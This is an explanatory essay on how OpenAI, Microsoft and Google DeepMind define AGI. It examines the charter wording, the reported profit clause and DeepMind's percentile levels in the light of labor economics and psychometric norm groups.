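# How AI companies define AGI by economic value and human percentiles

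## What are the three definitions, and what would count as borrowing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level, but people disagree about what the term means beyond that. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a group that tests AI models, gives the most common definition as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and credits Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularizing it among computer scientists in 2001. It also points out that the common definition of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

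AI companies have defined AGI in at least three ways. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2019 contract with Microsoft used almost the same wording, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a notice about exhibits in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

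Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI would reportedly be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the original report, by the news site The Information, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit test supplemented the wording about valuable work.

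In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the Levels of AGI, a grid that rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. Most of its levels are percentiles of "skilled adults", meaning adults who already have the skill a task requires.

| Definition | Who issued it | Year | What is compared with what | What the result was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
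| Charter definition | OpenAI | 2018 | AI systems with "humans", at most economically valuable work | A mission: OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit everyone |
| Sufficient AGI (the reported profit condition) | Microsoft and OpenAI | 2023 | The profits a system could generate with a fixed sum, about $100 billion | A contract: when some of Microsoft's rights would end |
| Levels of AGI | Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind | 2023 | An AI system with skilled adults, on a wide range of non-physical tasks | A rating scale for AI systems |

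These uses call for different amounts of precision. A vague goal can be enough for a mission, but it is harder to use in a contract. In October 2025 OpenAI still described Microsoft's exclusive rights as lasting until AGI, so a finding that AGI had arrived would have ended them. Willison remarks that companies signing such a deal need something more concrete than the charter's sentence. He thinks the clause ended in April 2026, when the two companies announced new terms. A rating scale needs to be precise enough that two people who rate the same system get roughly the same answer.

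The definitions also seem to require different levels of ability, as far as anyone can compare them. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter definition to their Level 4, "Exceptional", which requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Their Level 2, "Competent", requires only the 50th, and they think it best fits many older ideas of AGI. If they are right, a system could be AGI by many earlier definitions and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

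### Labor economics and economic value

Two of the definitions are written in terms of money and work. Labor economics, the main academic field concerned with work, studies employment and pay, such as why a nurse earns more in one city than in another, or what happens to typists when word processors get cheap. Labor economists mostly use records of wages, hours and occupations. Much of the difficulty is in estimating what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can observe what the typists would have earned without word processors.

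The economic value of something is the most people would give up to get it, which economists usually express in money. Suppose a client pays a translator $300 to translate a lease and would have paid up to $500. The translation is worth $500 to the client, but only the $300 price appears in financial accounts. If the translator does the same job free for a cousin, the cousin may gain just as much, but the work won't appear in wage records.

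The phrase "economically valuable work" could cover all work that somebody would pay for, or only work that somebody does pay for, which is much easier to count.

Morris and colleagues like economic value as a possible yardstick because it depends only on what a system can do, not on how it works inside. They have two worries. First, some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price, although they can show up indirectly (creativity sells books, and emotional intelligence might help somebody run a company). Second, a measure of realized value would miss a system's ability to do a valuable job if the system earned nothing from it, which could happen because the law forbids its use or customers dislike the idea.

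### Psychometrics, percentiles and norm groups

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, chiefly by tests. The Psychometric Society, the field's scholarly association, traces the word to the scientist Francis Galton, who in 1879 called it "the art of imposing measurement and number upon operations of the mind". The central problem is that nobody can see the trait itself. A tester has to infer verbal ability, for example, from the answers to forty vocabulary questions. The inference always has some error, which is why so much of the field is statistics.

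Psychometricians have standard names for the ways this can go wrong. In the National Academies Press *Glossary* of testing terms, reliability is how consistent scores stay when testers repeat the measurement. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores. If someone scores 35 out of 40 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, the vocabulary test is unreliable. If she scores 35 both times, it may still be a poor test of general intelligence, because it may mostly measure how many novels she has read.

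A percentile describes a score's position within a stated group. ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2024), the guide to an American graduate admissions test, defines it as the share of the group that scores below a given score. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, the tables for an American college entrance test, also includes people with the same score. On a short test, this difference matters more than one might expect. The psychology course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores* give the results of 52 test takers, of whom 28 score below 30 and 7 score exactly 30. A score of 30 is at the 54th percentile by the ETS method and the 67th by the College Board method. The notes count half of the ties, which gives a percentile rank of 61.

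Equal differences in score can also become unequal differences in percentile. In the College Board figures for all US students in the last two years of high school, an extra 100 points moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 69th if she starts at 1010, but only from the 97th to the 99th if she starts at 1410. According to the course notes, it makes no sense to average percentile ranks, because a step of one percentile does not correspond to a fixed difference in score.

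A percentile depends on the norm group, the set of people against whom a tester compares a score. An SAT score of 1200 is at the 81st percentile among all US students, including those who would not normally take the test, but at the 75th among recent graduates who took it. The score needed for the 90th percentile, DeepMind's threshold for its "Expert" level, is 1290 in the first group and 1360 in the second. ETS makes the same point about the GRE. A score of 155 in quantitative reasoning is above its reported mean for people who plan to study education (148) but below the mean for future engineers (161).

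A percentile without a norm group is therefore close to meaningless. The testing profession's published standards, as quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, require that norms refer to clearly described populations. Anyone who reports a norming study should also state how they drew the sample, how many people they tested and when.

Some scores don't need a norm group, though. An airline pilot's qualifying exam compares the candidate with a fixed standard, so a candidate who falls short fails even if everyone else does too. Psychometricians call this a criterion-referenced score.

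### Four signs of borrowing

The companies' definitions of AGI use words that sound like those of labor economics and psychometrics, which are both much older than the definitions. Four kinds of evidence would help determine whether the companies borrowed anything from these fields.

The clearest evidence of borrowing is a documented link, either a citation or a statement by someone who drafted the text about where the idea came from. In a related example, Morris and colleagues describe the AI Safety Levels of Anthropic, another AI company, as inspired by biosafety levels, the grades of containment for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A link like that more or less settles where the idea came from. The absence of a link is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the document. Academics usually cite their sources, so it would be a little odd for them to draw on a field and never mention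 it, but mission statements aren't expected to have footnotes and contracts rarely do.

A shared concept, meaning an idea that the definition and the field use in the same sense, is weaker evidence of borrowing because some of these ideas are much older than the fields. People ranked one another and paid more for useful work long before anyone studied either practice professionally. For example, a teacher can tell a parent that a child is in the top tenth of the class without borrowing from psychometrics.

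A definition shares a method with a field if whoever applies it follows the same steps as a specialist in that field. In psychometrics, those steps would be choosing a population, testing a sample of it under uniform conditions and publishing the spread of scores. In labor economics, they might be listing the tasks in an occupation and weighting them by hours or pay. A shared method is less likely to be a coincidence, because the steps are specific and rather laborious.

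Finally, a company could inherit data that researchers in the field have already collected. If it gave an AI system the SAT and looked up the result in the College Board tables, it would inherit a norm group of American teenagers, along with the College Board's decisions about which students to include and how to weight them. This would be true even if nobody at the company had studied psychometrics.

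These signs don't always appear together, and vocabulary is the easiest to borrow. For example, a company that sells translation software might announce that its software performs "at the 90th percentile of professional translators" after three engineers met, read a dozen of its translations, and agreed that they were better than most of what they had seen from agencies. The engineers settled on 90 as a fair way to put that. The claim uses the word "percentile" and refers to a group of skilled people, but no translator took a test, so there are no scores from which to calculate a percentile.

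A rival company could make the same announcement after running a test. It could pay 400 translators to work on the same texts under the same time limit, have judges mark every translation without knowing who wrote it, and find that the software outscored 360 of them. The claim might still be wrong, perhaps because the best translators were too busy to take part or the judges disagreed with one another. But a critic could check for these problems by asking for the sample and the marks, neither of which exists for the engineers' claim.

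Ancestry matters mainly because anyone who borrows a method also gets the results of other people's long experience with it, good and bad. Psychometricians know how to estimate the error in a score and how to check whether judges agree. They also know that norms go out of date, and that a test designed for one population may measure something else in another. Morris and colleagues raise a version of this last problem. They would consider tests based on psychological theories of intelligence for a future AGI benchmark, but only after someone has checked that the tests suit computers, since many may not be valid for them.

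Labor economics similarly offers a useful tool with a known drawback. Money gives a common unit, so an hour of plumbing and an hour of bookkeeping can be added together. But pay reflects scarcity as well as usefulness, so a task can lose most of its price while remaining just as necessary.

Some critics make the much broader charge that the whole idea of AGI inherits the faults of intelligence testing. Whether a particular definition inherits them depends partly on what its drafters borrowed. If they borrowed the method or the data, the old objections to intelligence tests may well apply, but if they borrowed only a word, a critic has to show that they made the same mistake independently.

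## What does OpenAI's charter definition say, and where did it come from?

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit. The charter is about a page long, and its mission statement defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without giving examples or a test.

One of the charter's commitments depends on its definition of AGI. OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can estimate without some idea of what counts as success. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that suggests OpenAI arguably reached this point in June 2025, when Altman wrote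 that "the takeoff has started", but OpenAI kept competing.

### The sentence, clause by clause

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system finishes a job without help once somebody assigns it, or that it also works out which jobs need doing. A system that does a month of bookkeeping without a mistake, but only when the business owner asks, would fit the first meaning but not the second. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, gave a hint about this at a U.S. House hearing in June 2018, when he compared AGI to the internet, but with growing autonomy and "taking action on people's behalf". That sounds like an assistant that takes instructions. But one of his examples of the work AGI would do was starting companies, and founders mostly have to decide for themselves what to do next.

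A smaller problem is that the plural "systems" could cover ten thousand separate programs, each better than people at one task, that together outperform humans at most work. Few people would call any of them AGI, and OpenAI probably didn't mean this. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, his written evidence for the hearing, contrasts narrow AI with general AI and describes AGI as something developed for a whole spectrum of tasks rather than a single use.

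"Outperform" rules out a tie, but it could refer to the quality of the work alone or to quality for the money. A system that drafts slightly better contracts than a good lawyer but costs ten times as much to run outperforms the lawyer only in the first sense. It is also unclear whether the system has to outperform humans on the job. If a system diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors in a careful trial, but the law didn't let it practise, it would have outperformed doctors without making any patient healthier.

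The vaguest word in the definition is probably "humans". The average adult can't audit a company, remove an appendix or translate a Portuguese lease, so a system could beat the average adult at most paid work and still be very bad at nearly all of it. The comparison makes more sense with people who do the work for a living, but then it matters whether the system has to beat a typical professional or the best one. A system that reads X-rays better than 60% of radiologists would meet only the lower standard.

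Brockman seems to have had a high standard in mind. Among the steps on the way to AGI, he listed surgery with more precision, safety and efficiency than human surgeons can manage. If a system that isn't yet AGI does better than any surgeon, AGI itself presumably has to beat more than the typical worker. This fits with the 99th percentile that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose when they matched the charter definition to their own scale. Still, the surgery example is one item in a list of hopes, and Brockman never named a comparison group. He also didn't discuss whether "humans" includes teams, which matters because a system might design engine parts better than any single engineer but not as well as a department of five hundred.

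The phrase "most economically valuable work" could mean the majority of work that has economic value, or the work that has the most value. At the hearing, Congressman Randy Weber paraphrased it as "the most economically valuable work" and asked Brockman to define it. According to the House transcript, Brockman mentioned starting companies and "very high intellectual work", then cleaning up disaster sites, which people can't do very well today. A system that negotiated mergers better than anyone but couldn't drive a bus or look after a toddler might outperform humans at the work with the most value per hour, but not at anything close to a majority of all work.

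"Most" almost certainly means "the greater part of" here, since Altman's draft of the charter has a hyphen in "economically-valuable" that ties those two words together. But that could mean most jobs, tasks, hours or pay. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who testified alongside Brockman, said that a nurse in an intensive care unit does hundreds of different tasks in a shift. A system that did three quarters of those tasks better than nurses but couldn't do the rest would outperform humans at most of the tasks, but it couldn't do a nurse's job. OpenAI didn't say how to weight the tasks.

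It is unclear whether the definition covers manual work. A system with no body could still do every desk job better than people. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI probably doesn't mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. But that is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, when it was training robot hands. In July 2017, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, in one of the founders' emails that OpenAI (2024) released during its dispute with Musk. Someone who expected that had no reason to leave manual work out of the definition.

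It is also unclear whether "economically valuable" covers unpaid work such as raising one's own children, which some parents pay nannies to do. OpenAI didn't specify which year's jobs count, either. In 1800 most work in most countries was farm work, so a machine that farmed better than people would have met the definition then but would fall far short of it now. Similarly, AI systems might come to outperform humans at most of the work people did in 2018 while people move into new jobs that the systems do badly. Those systems would be AGI if judged by the jobs of 2018, but not if judged by the jobs people do now.

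### Who wrote the sentence, and why

OpenAI's founders talked about AGI for years without mentioning work. In June 2015, Altman proposed a laboratory to "create the first general AI", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In February 2016, Sutskever wrote about "full human level AI". His July 2017 email, which OpenAI published along with the other emails, lists mental abilities that were still missing for AGI, such as curiosity, the ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations, and the ability to find underlying causes as a scientist does.

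The wording about work appears in an email that Altman sent to Musk on 2 April 2018, reproduced in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman attached the charter, said OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for thoughts. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later.

The draft differed from the final text in one important way, defining AGI by superiority at "most economically-valuable creative work". The word "creative" was gone by 18 April, when Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave Congress the published version. The other changes were trivial ("assiduously" became "diligently").

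Removing "creative" changed the definition quite a lot. The draft required a system to be better than people at work like designing products and writing novels, but not at processing invoices or packing boxes. The published definition also counts routine work, and there is a great deal of it. If routine work is more than half of the total, a system that was superb at it but mediocre at anything original might pass the published definition, though it would fail the draft.

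The idea seems to have survived the edit, though. In June, Brockman's examples of economically valuable work were "starting companies, making business deals, and writing books", all of which are fairly creative. He added that AGI would have to be smart in a way that traditional "uncreative computers" were not. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained why it dropped the word, but perhaps it was hard to define or made the goal sound too narrow.

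There is no named drafter either. In the charter, OpenAI credits feedback from "many people internal and external" to the company. The best-documented individual contribution is to another passage, the promise to help a rival that was ahead. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker's investigation, reports that Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, argued for that promise in his notes. He thus influenced the charter, but this doesn't connect him with the definition.

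Congress heard about the charter twice within three months, with little explanation either time. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) included the full text. It also spent several paragraphs on jobs and cited two very different forecasts for 2020. The World Economic Forum predicted that AI would destroy 7 million jobs and create 2 million, while the consultancy Gartner predicted that it would destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million. So people at OpenAI were reading labor market forecasts in the same month that the company published a definition based on work, but Clark didn't connect the forecasts to the definition.

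Brockman came closer, because Weber asked him directly. He said that the field had not entirely agreed on a definition of AGI and that this was OpenAI's version. In writing, he called it a "working definition" and described AGI itself as "more of an arbitrary marker" for a world with transformative technology. His first recommendation to Congress was to measure progress in AI better. But his main measurement was the computing power used in the largest training runs, which had grown 300,000-fold over six years, and he gave no figure for how much work AI systems could do.

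The most likely reason for the economic wording is that OpenAI's mission was about sharing benefits. Brockman argued that if AGI could produce as much value as a hundred Microsofts, a small group of people shouldn't keep all of it. Defining AGI by the valuable work it can do supports that argument. Fundraising may also have influenced the wording. Three weeks after Altman sent his draft, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who also worked for Musk, told Musk that the company planned to raise funds by selling equity with a fixed maximum return. These motives are guesses based on what was happening at the time, and nobody involved has confirmed them.

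### Earlier definitions based on work

Mark Gubrud judged AI partly by the work it could do before OpenAI did. As Morris and colleagues quote his 1997 article, he required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Nilsson wanted AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, so the test could measure partial progress as well as final success.

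Surveys of AI researchers needed a definition so that everyone would be predicting the same thing. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked instead when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

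| Standard | How much work | How well | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence | Usable in place of a human intelligence | Not stated |
| Nilsson, 2005 | A fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptably | Not stated |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | Not stated |
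| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | Not stated |

The charter's definition most closely resembles the one in Müller and Bostrom's question, since both require machines to do "most" of the work. But Müller and Bostrom required machines only to match a typical human, while OpenAI required them to outperform humans and didn't specify which humans. Grace and colleagues included a condition on cost, which OpenAI's definition lacks.

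Their survey also shows how much wording can matter. They asked some of the researchers about machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within about 45 years, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only after about 120 years. The two events should arrive at about the same time, because an occupation is made of tasks.

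OpenAI could have drawn its charter definition from one of these earlier definitions. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reports the survey and its definition. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* says that Musk and Altman had both read the book, and that both had met Bostrom by the end of 2015. In February 2018, two months before the charter, OpenAI staff and researchers at Bostrom's Oxford institute helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, which Clark discusses in his testimony.

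This evidence shows that people at OpenAI could have known about the earlier definitions. It doesn't show that anyone there had the survey question in mind, let alone Nilsson's test. OpenAI cited no predecessor, as one would expect in a charter. It could also have arrived at the idea independently, since anyone who wants to describe a machine as capable as a person without arguing about consciousness will soon think of asking whether it could do a person's job. Although the charter's definition strongly resembles the earlier ones, the evidence that it came from them is circumstantial.

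### OpenAI's other definitions

In its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI restated its mission but departed from the charter's wording, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It also described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", much as Brockman had called it an arbitrary marker. The newer definition was still on OpenAI's *About* page in November 2026.

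A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that reasons better than nearly anyone but loses track of any job longer than an afternoon would be generally smarter than humans, yet it would do badly at most jobs. A system no smarter than an average office worker might still outperform office workers at most of what they do, because it works a hundred times faster and without lapses in attention. The 2023 wording doesn't mention work, value or autonomy, so it also avoids the question of whether manual labor counts. But it requires people to decide what "smarter" means, which psychologists have argued about for over a century.

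OpenAI's annual tax filings use a third wording, "general-purpose artificial intelligence." Willison compared the mission statements in these filings and found that the phrase first appeared in the one for 2021.

More recently, OpenAI has tended to leave AGI undefined. Its April 2026 statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), uses the term only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, and doesn't define it. It focuses on who will hold power over AI and how everyone can share in the prosperity. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, contrasts the charter, which was mainly about safety and long-term risk, with the principles, which present AI as a tool that is already changing society. A policy agenda published in June (OpenAI, 2026) repeats the mission, again without defining AGI. By the end of November, Altman and Brockman were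 writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* about limits on how capable "superintelligence" should become relative to people.

OpenAI didn't withdraw the charter when it published the principles, and the old definition was still online in June. OpenAI therefore has one definition based on work, another based on being smarter, and several recent documents that give no definition. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI thinks it has built AGI would first have to ask which definition it is using.

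### DeepMind's objections, and a reply

Morris and colleagues worry about economic value because some abilities have no clear price and a capable system earns nothing until somebody deploys it. Both worries are objections to the charter definition in particular.

In OpenAI's charter, "economically valuable" describes the work, and the system has to outperform people at that work. The charter doesn't mention replacing anyone. A system that diagnoses better than doctors therefore meets the definition for diagnosis even if it is never used commercially. The complaint about deployment depends on reading the charter as a claim about economic results. Morris and colleagues read it that way in places, referring to "OpenAI's threshold of labor replacement".

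Morris and colleagues draw the same distinction, saying that a definition based on reaching some level of labor substitution would require deployment, while one based on being capable of substituting for labor would not. The charter definition, read literally, is based on capability. For contrast, Morris and colleagues discuss a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to give an AI system $100,000 and see whether it can make $1,000,000 within several months. That test measures income, and a system can't pass it without trading with people.

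A weaker form of the complaint still holds. Deployment is not part of the definition, but for some kinds of work it may be the only convincing way to find out whether a system meets it. Researchers can test diagnosis on old cases whose outcomes they already know. It is much harder to see how they could show that a system is better than people at starting companies, which was Brockman's own first example, without letting it start some.

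The complaint about price is harder to answer, because the definition requires only "most" of the work. A system could pass by doing accounting, programming and logistics, and still be useless at comforting a grieving friend or seeing why a joke is funny. OpenAI could reply that emotional intelligence does have a price, because nurses, teachers and salespeople all use it at work. Brockman also expected that a system general enough to qualify would be useful well beyond commerce, for example in international disputes and lawmaking, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. That may be acceptable to a company that mainly wants to know when AI will transform the economy, but it is a more serious fault in a definition of general intelligence.

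## Does "economically valuable work" follow labor economics?

OpenAI never explained how to add up economically valuable work, so it is unclear what would count as "most" of it. Labor economists face a similar problem when they ask how much work machines could take over. They usually use the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that either people or machines can do. The definition in OpenAI's charter also compares people with machines, but only on how well they do the work. Employers in the task model also consider what the work costs, so the two approaches can lead to quite different conclusions about the same machine.

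### How the task model works

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) sets out the model to explain why American firms and industries that bought computers also hired more college graduates. Economists often called this pattern "skill-biased technical change", which names it without explaining it. The paper looks for an explanation in what computers do.

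They described work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object or performing a calculation. They separated routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, from nonroutine tasks, whose rules nobody understands well enough to program. The distinction has little to do with how hard people find the work. In 2003 a bookkeeper's arithmetic was routine, while driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check were nonroutine, although most adults could drive and read handwriting.

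Autor and colleagues then worked out what cheaper computers would do to pay and employment. In their model, the economy's output $Q$ is

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $L_R$ is routine labor, $C$ is computers, $L_N$ is nonroutine labor, and $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labor add together, so an employer can swap one for the other and will buy whichever is cheaper. As computers get cheaper, the wage for routine work has to fall too. But routine and nonroutine work multiply each other, so more of one makes the other more productive. For example, a lawyer who can search old cases quickly does better research in an hour than one who can't. Some workers therefore leave routine tasks for nonroutine ones, depending on their talents.

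To test this, Autor and colleagues matched US government descriptions of occupations with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, labor moved from routine tasks to analysis and communication, mainly in the industries that were computerizing fastest. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the shift was small and statistically insignificant. The model could explain about 60% of the estimated growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name, which a count of job titles would have missed.

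This evidence is observational. Autor and colleagues point out that the ideal test would compare two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers. But they found the same shifts among workers with the same level of education, which makes it less likely that a better-educated workforce caused them.

Daron Acemoglu and Autor generalized the model in 2011 so that machines and workers with different skills compete for a wide range of tasks. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) focuses on two opposite effects of technology. Machines displace labor when they take over tasks that people used to do, but new tasks in which people have an advantage bring labor back (the "reinstatement effect"). Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster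 displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

Automating one task can also increase demand for people to do another. Suppose a hotel buys kiosks because checking in a guest costs $4 of a receptionist's time but only $1 at a kiosk. Calming a guest whose room has flooded costs $10 of the receptionist's time and would cost far more by machine, so the receptionist keeps that task. The savings may let the hotel cut its rates and fill more rooms, and the extra guests would bring more problems for receptionists to handle. The hotel could end up with fewer or more receptionists, depending on whether the kiosks save more hours of work than the extra guests add.

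### "Most" depends on what one counts

The choice of weights can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Consider an imaginary economy with four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Clerical work | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Care | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Manual work | 20% | 25% | 20% |

An AI system that is better than people at all desk analysis and clerical work covers 60% of tasks, 40% of hours and 60% of wages. It outperforms people at most work if one counts tasks or wages, but not if one counts hours. A different system that is better than people at clerical work and care covers 50% of tasks, 55% of hours and 35% of wages, so it outperforms people at most work only if one counts hours. People who agree about what both systems can do might still disagree about which one is AGI.

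The number of tasks is probably the worst of these measures, because it depends on how finely somebody divides the work. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists "Teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" as a single task for economists. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break it into much smaller tasks, such as preparing slides, grading problem sets and noticing from students' faces whether they are following. If O*NET listed these separately, teaching would become a larger share of tasks without anybody doing more of it.

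Hours are harder to manipulate, but they give an hour of brain surgery the same weight as an hour of stacking shelves. That makes sense for measuring how much of people's working lives could change, but it is a strange way to measure economic value.

Wages come closest to the charter's wording. An economist applying the definition would probably start with the wage bill, the total pay for each kind of work. But this measure gives well-paid work a lot of weight. In the imaginary economy, desk analysis takes up a fifth of the hours but earns almost half of the pay, so a system that was superb at desk analysis and slightly better than people at one of the other three kinds of work would meet the definition.

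### Automation changes the weights

Wages and prices also change when machines take over the work. In the imaginary economy, people spend 60 of every 100 dollars on office work. Suppose AI systems start doing all of it and its price falls by 90%, while the prices of care and manual work stay the same and people keep buying the same amount of each kind of work. Spending on office work drops from 60 dollars to 6 and total spending from 100 dollars to 46, so the share of office work falls to 6/46, or about 13%.

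The AI systems are as good at office work as they were before the price fell, but the share of work at which they outperform people, measured by spending, has dropped from 60% to 13%. By that measure, they would no longer count as AGI, because they lowered the price of office work.

The assumption that people buy the same amount is a strong one, because people usually buy more of something that gets 90% cheaper. The result depends on how much more:

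| Office work bought at the lower price | Its share of total spending |
|---|---|
| Same amount as before | 13% |
| 3 times as much | 31% |
| 10 times as much | 60% |
| 20 times as much | 75% |

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. At zero, they don't switch at all, which gives the 13%. At one, they buy just enough more of the cheaper good to keep its share of spending constant. Autor and colleagues used an elasticity of one between routine and nonroutine work, mostly to keep the mathematics simple. Korinek and Suh generally assume a value below one, so in their model the work that machines make cheap takes up a shrinking share of spending.

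Nobody knows how much demand for work would grow if AI made it cheaper, and the answer probably varies a lot between kinds of work. People might want ten times as much software if it were cheap enough, but very few would want ten times as many tax returns.

Spending also differs from wages once machines do the work. If AI systems did all the office work, people would earn no wages from it, however much customers spent on it. Measured by wages alone, office work would then have no economic value.

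Fixing the weights in a particular year would avoid this, as statisticians do when they price the same basket of groceries every month. OpenAI could have defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most of the paid work of 2018, weighted by that year's wages. Later price changes would not affect the result. But the list would leave out the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo think are important for bringing people back into work, so it would be better for judging whether an AI system has improved than for judging how much people still contribute.

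### Why outperforming people is different from replacing them

A system could meet the charter's definition without taking anyone's job. The task model helps explain how this could happen even if the system were better than people at everything.

Economists distinguish between absolute advantage, which means producing more in the same time, and comparative advantage, which means giving up less of something else. David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. "Outperform" sounds like absolute advantage, but comparative advantage determines who should do what.

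Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or handle 40 customer complaints in an hour, while a person can draft 1 contract or handle 10 complaints. A company with limited computing time moves one hour of it from complaints to contracts, which produces 20 more contracts but leaves 40 complaints unanswered. Four people then spend an hour handling those complaints instead of drafting one contract each. The company has handled as many complaints as before and has 16 more contracts, so it should keep the people even though the AI system is better at both tasks.

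This argument doesn't guarantee good pay. A person who handles complaints for an hour saves the company a quarter of an hour of computing time. If computing costs eight dollars an hour and the company can buy as much as it likes, it won't pay the person more than two dollars an hour. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a general version of this limit for an economy with AGI. In its model, the long-run wage of people who compete with AI systems equals the cost of the computing power needed to replace them at whichever of their tasks requires the most.

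Restrepo also corrects a common misunderstanding of Ricardo's principle by explaining that AI systems could do both kinds of work, instead of leaving one to people. In the textbook story, two countries each specialize in one product, but when one country is much bigger than the other, it makes both, and its costs set the prices. With enough computing power, AI systems would likewise draft all the contracts and handle most of the complaints.

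An AI system can also be better than people at a task and still cost too much to use. *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. The analysis estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of those tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate covers one technology, and AI has improved a great deal since then, but it illustrates how an AI system could do a task well for years before any employer had a reason to buy it.

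Law and custom can also keep people in jobs. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, since a society might decide not to replace them even if it could. They call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that, if there are enough of them, wages could keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

It is less clear how to treat work that customers value partly because a person does it. Restrepo expects enough computing power to make up for a missing "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because a machine provides it. His argument is fairly convincing for medicine, where most patients mainly want to get better.

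Thompson and colleagues reply with the example of athletes. A machine that ran 100 meters in five seconds would beat every sprinter but couldn't replace them, because people watch sports for the human struggle and achievement. This has already happened in chess, where computers have played better than the world champion for decades and people still follow the human championship.

A machine can be better than professional athletes or chess players at running or chess and still be worse at what their audiences pay for, so it is hard to say whether it has outperformed them. Athletes are too few to matter much to a count of "most" work, but many customers may also prefer a human waiter or teacher, at least slightly. If "outperform" means doing whatever customers will pay for, these preferences could keep an AI system below the threshold in OpenAI's charter no matter how capable it became.

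### Pay, value and unpaid work

Wages are also an imperfect measure of economic value because pay reflects scarcity as well as usefulness. In the imaginary economy, care takes up 35% of hours and earns 20% of wages. The gap may exist only because many people are able and willing to do care work, and care's share of wages doesn't measure how much families would give up to keep it.

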